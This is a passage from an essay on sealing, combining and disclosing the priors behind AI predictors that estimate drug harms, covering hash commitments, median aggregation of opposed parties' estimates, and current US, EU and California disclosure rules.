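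Some priors are hard to state. If a predictor starts from an existing language model, its prior is spread over billions of weights. The developer can easily commit to those weights by publishing a hash, but a toxicologist who later inspected them couldn't read the prior from them. The developer could also let outsiders ask the starting model several thousand questions before training it on the contested data. The answers would show what the prior implies, at least for those questions.

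A commitment can also hold an honest laboratory to a mistake. The food inspector who suspected her test strips after five positive results was right to add a hypothesis she hadn't listed. A laboratory should be able to do the same if it keeps running the old version, reports both answers and explains the change. It might report "9% under the sealed prior, 55% after we added evidence from older drugs". A steerer could still propose many sensible revisions and carry out only the ones that lower the estimate of harm. If each revision were independently as likely to raise the estimate as to lower it, ten in a row would all move it the same way once in 512 times. But honest revisions may share a cause, so a run like that would justify questions more than an accusation.

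### Priors set by opposed parties

A hospital could use priors from people who disagree instead of trusting one developer to be neutral. Drug trials already work a little like this. The company wants to sell the drug, while the FDA has to answer for it if it harms people. The FDA advises companies to allow time for agreeing on a prior with the agency.

The result depends heavily on how the parties combine their numbers. Suppose the manufacturer sincerely puts the chance of late damage at 10%, given that the drug works, and a competitor puts it at 90%. Averaging either the probabilities or the log-odds gives 50%. If the manufacturer instead claims 0.1%, averaging the probabilities gives 45%, but averaging the log-odds gives 9%, well under the hospital's limit of 20%. Averaging log-odds is therefore a poor choice when the parties have a reason to exaggerate, though some statisticians defend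 the method.

With more parties, the median is safer. If five parties name 5%, 10%, 30%, 60% and 90%, the median is 30%, and the manufacturer can't lower the median by changing its 5% to zero. Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 that nobody gains by misreporting when the median is used, if each party wants the result to be as close as possible to its preferred figure. Each party could publish a hash of its number before anyone reveals theirs, so that none could react to the others.

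The method's weak point is the list of parties. If the manufacturer finds two friendly institutes that both say zero, the median of the seven numbers is 10%, and the hospital buys the drug. The parties may also all overlook the same hypothesis. Still, a competitor has reason to look for harms that the manufacturer left out, so the method is better at filling gaps in a hypothesis space than at choosing a number.

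### Disclosure duties

Since 2007, American law has required companies to register most drug trials, but no comparable duty seems to exist for an AI system's prior.

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring this. Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documents that cover "the key design choices including the rationale and assumptions made", and give them to the EU's AI Office on request. A prior would plausibly count as a key design choice, but the documents aren't public and don't have to be written before training. Developers must also publish a summary of their training data. They have to list the largest web domains they collected from, so the summary could reveal a heavy reliance on one source, but not that a follow-up study is missing from the data.

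California requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training datasets, and a separate law makes the largest developers publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Neither law mentions priors or hypothesis spaces. Some companies also publish long documents about how their models should behave, which helps people spot departures from the stated policy, but outsiders can't verify that the company trained the model accordingly. The EU's rules for the most powerful models have the same weakness because they depend on how much computation went into training, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues point out that regulators have to rely on the developer's own report of that amount.

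Even without a law, a hospital can write into its contract that it will buy only a predictor whose developer sealed the prior before a certain date, and that an auditor the hospital chooses may open the sealed file.
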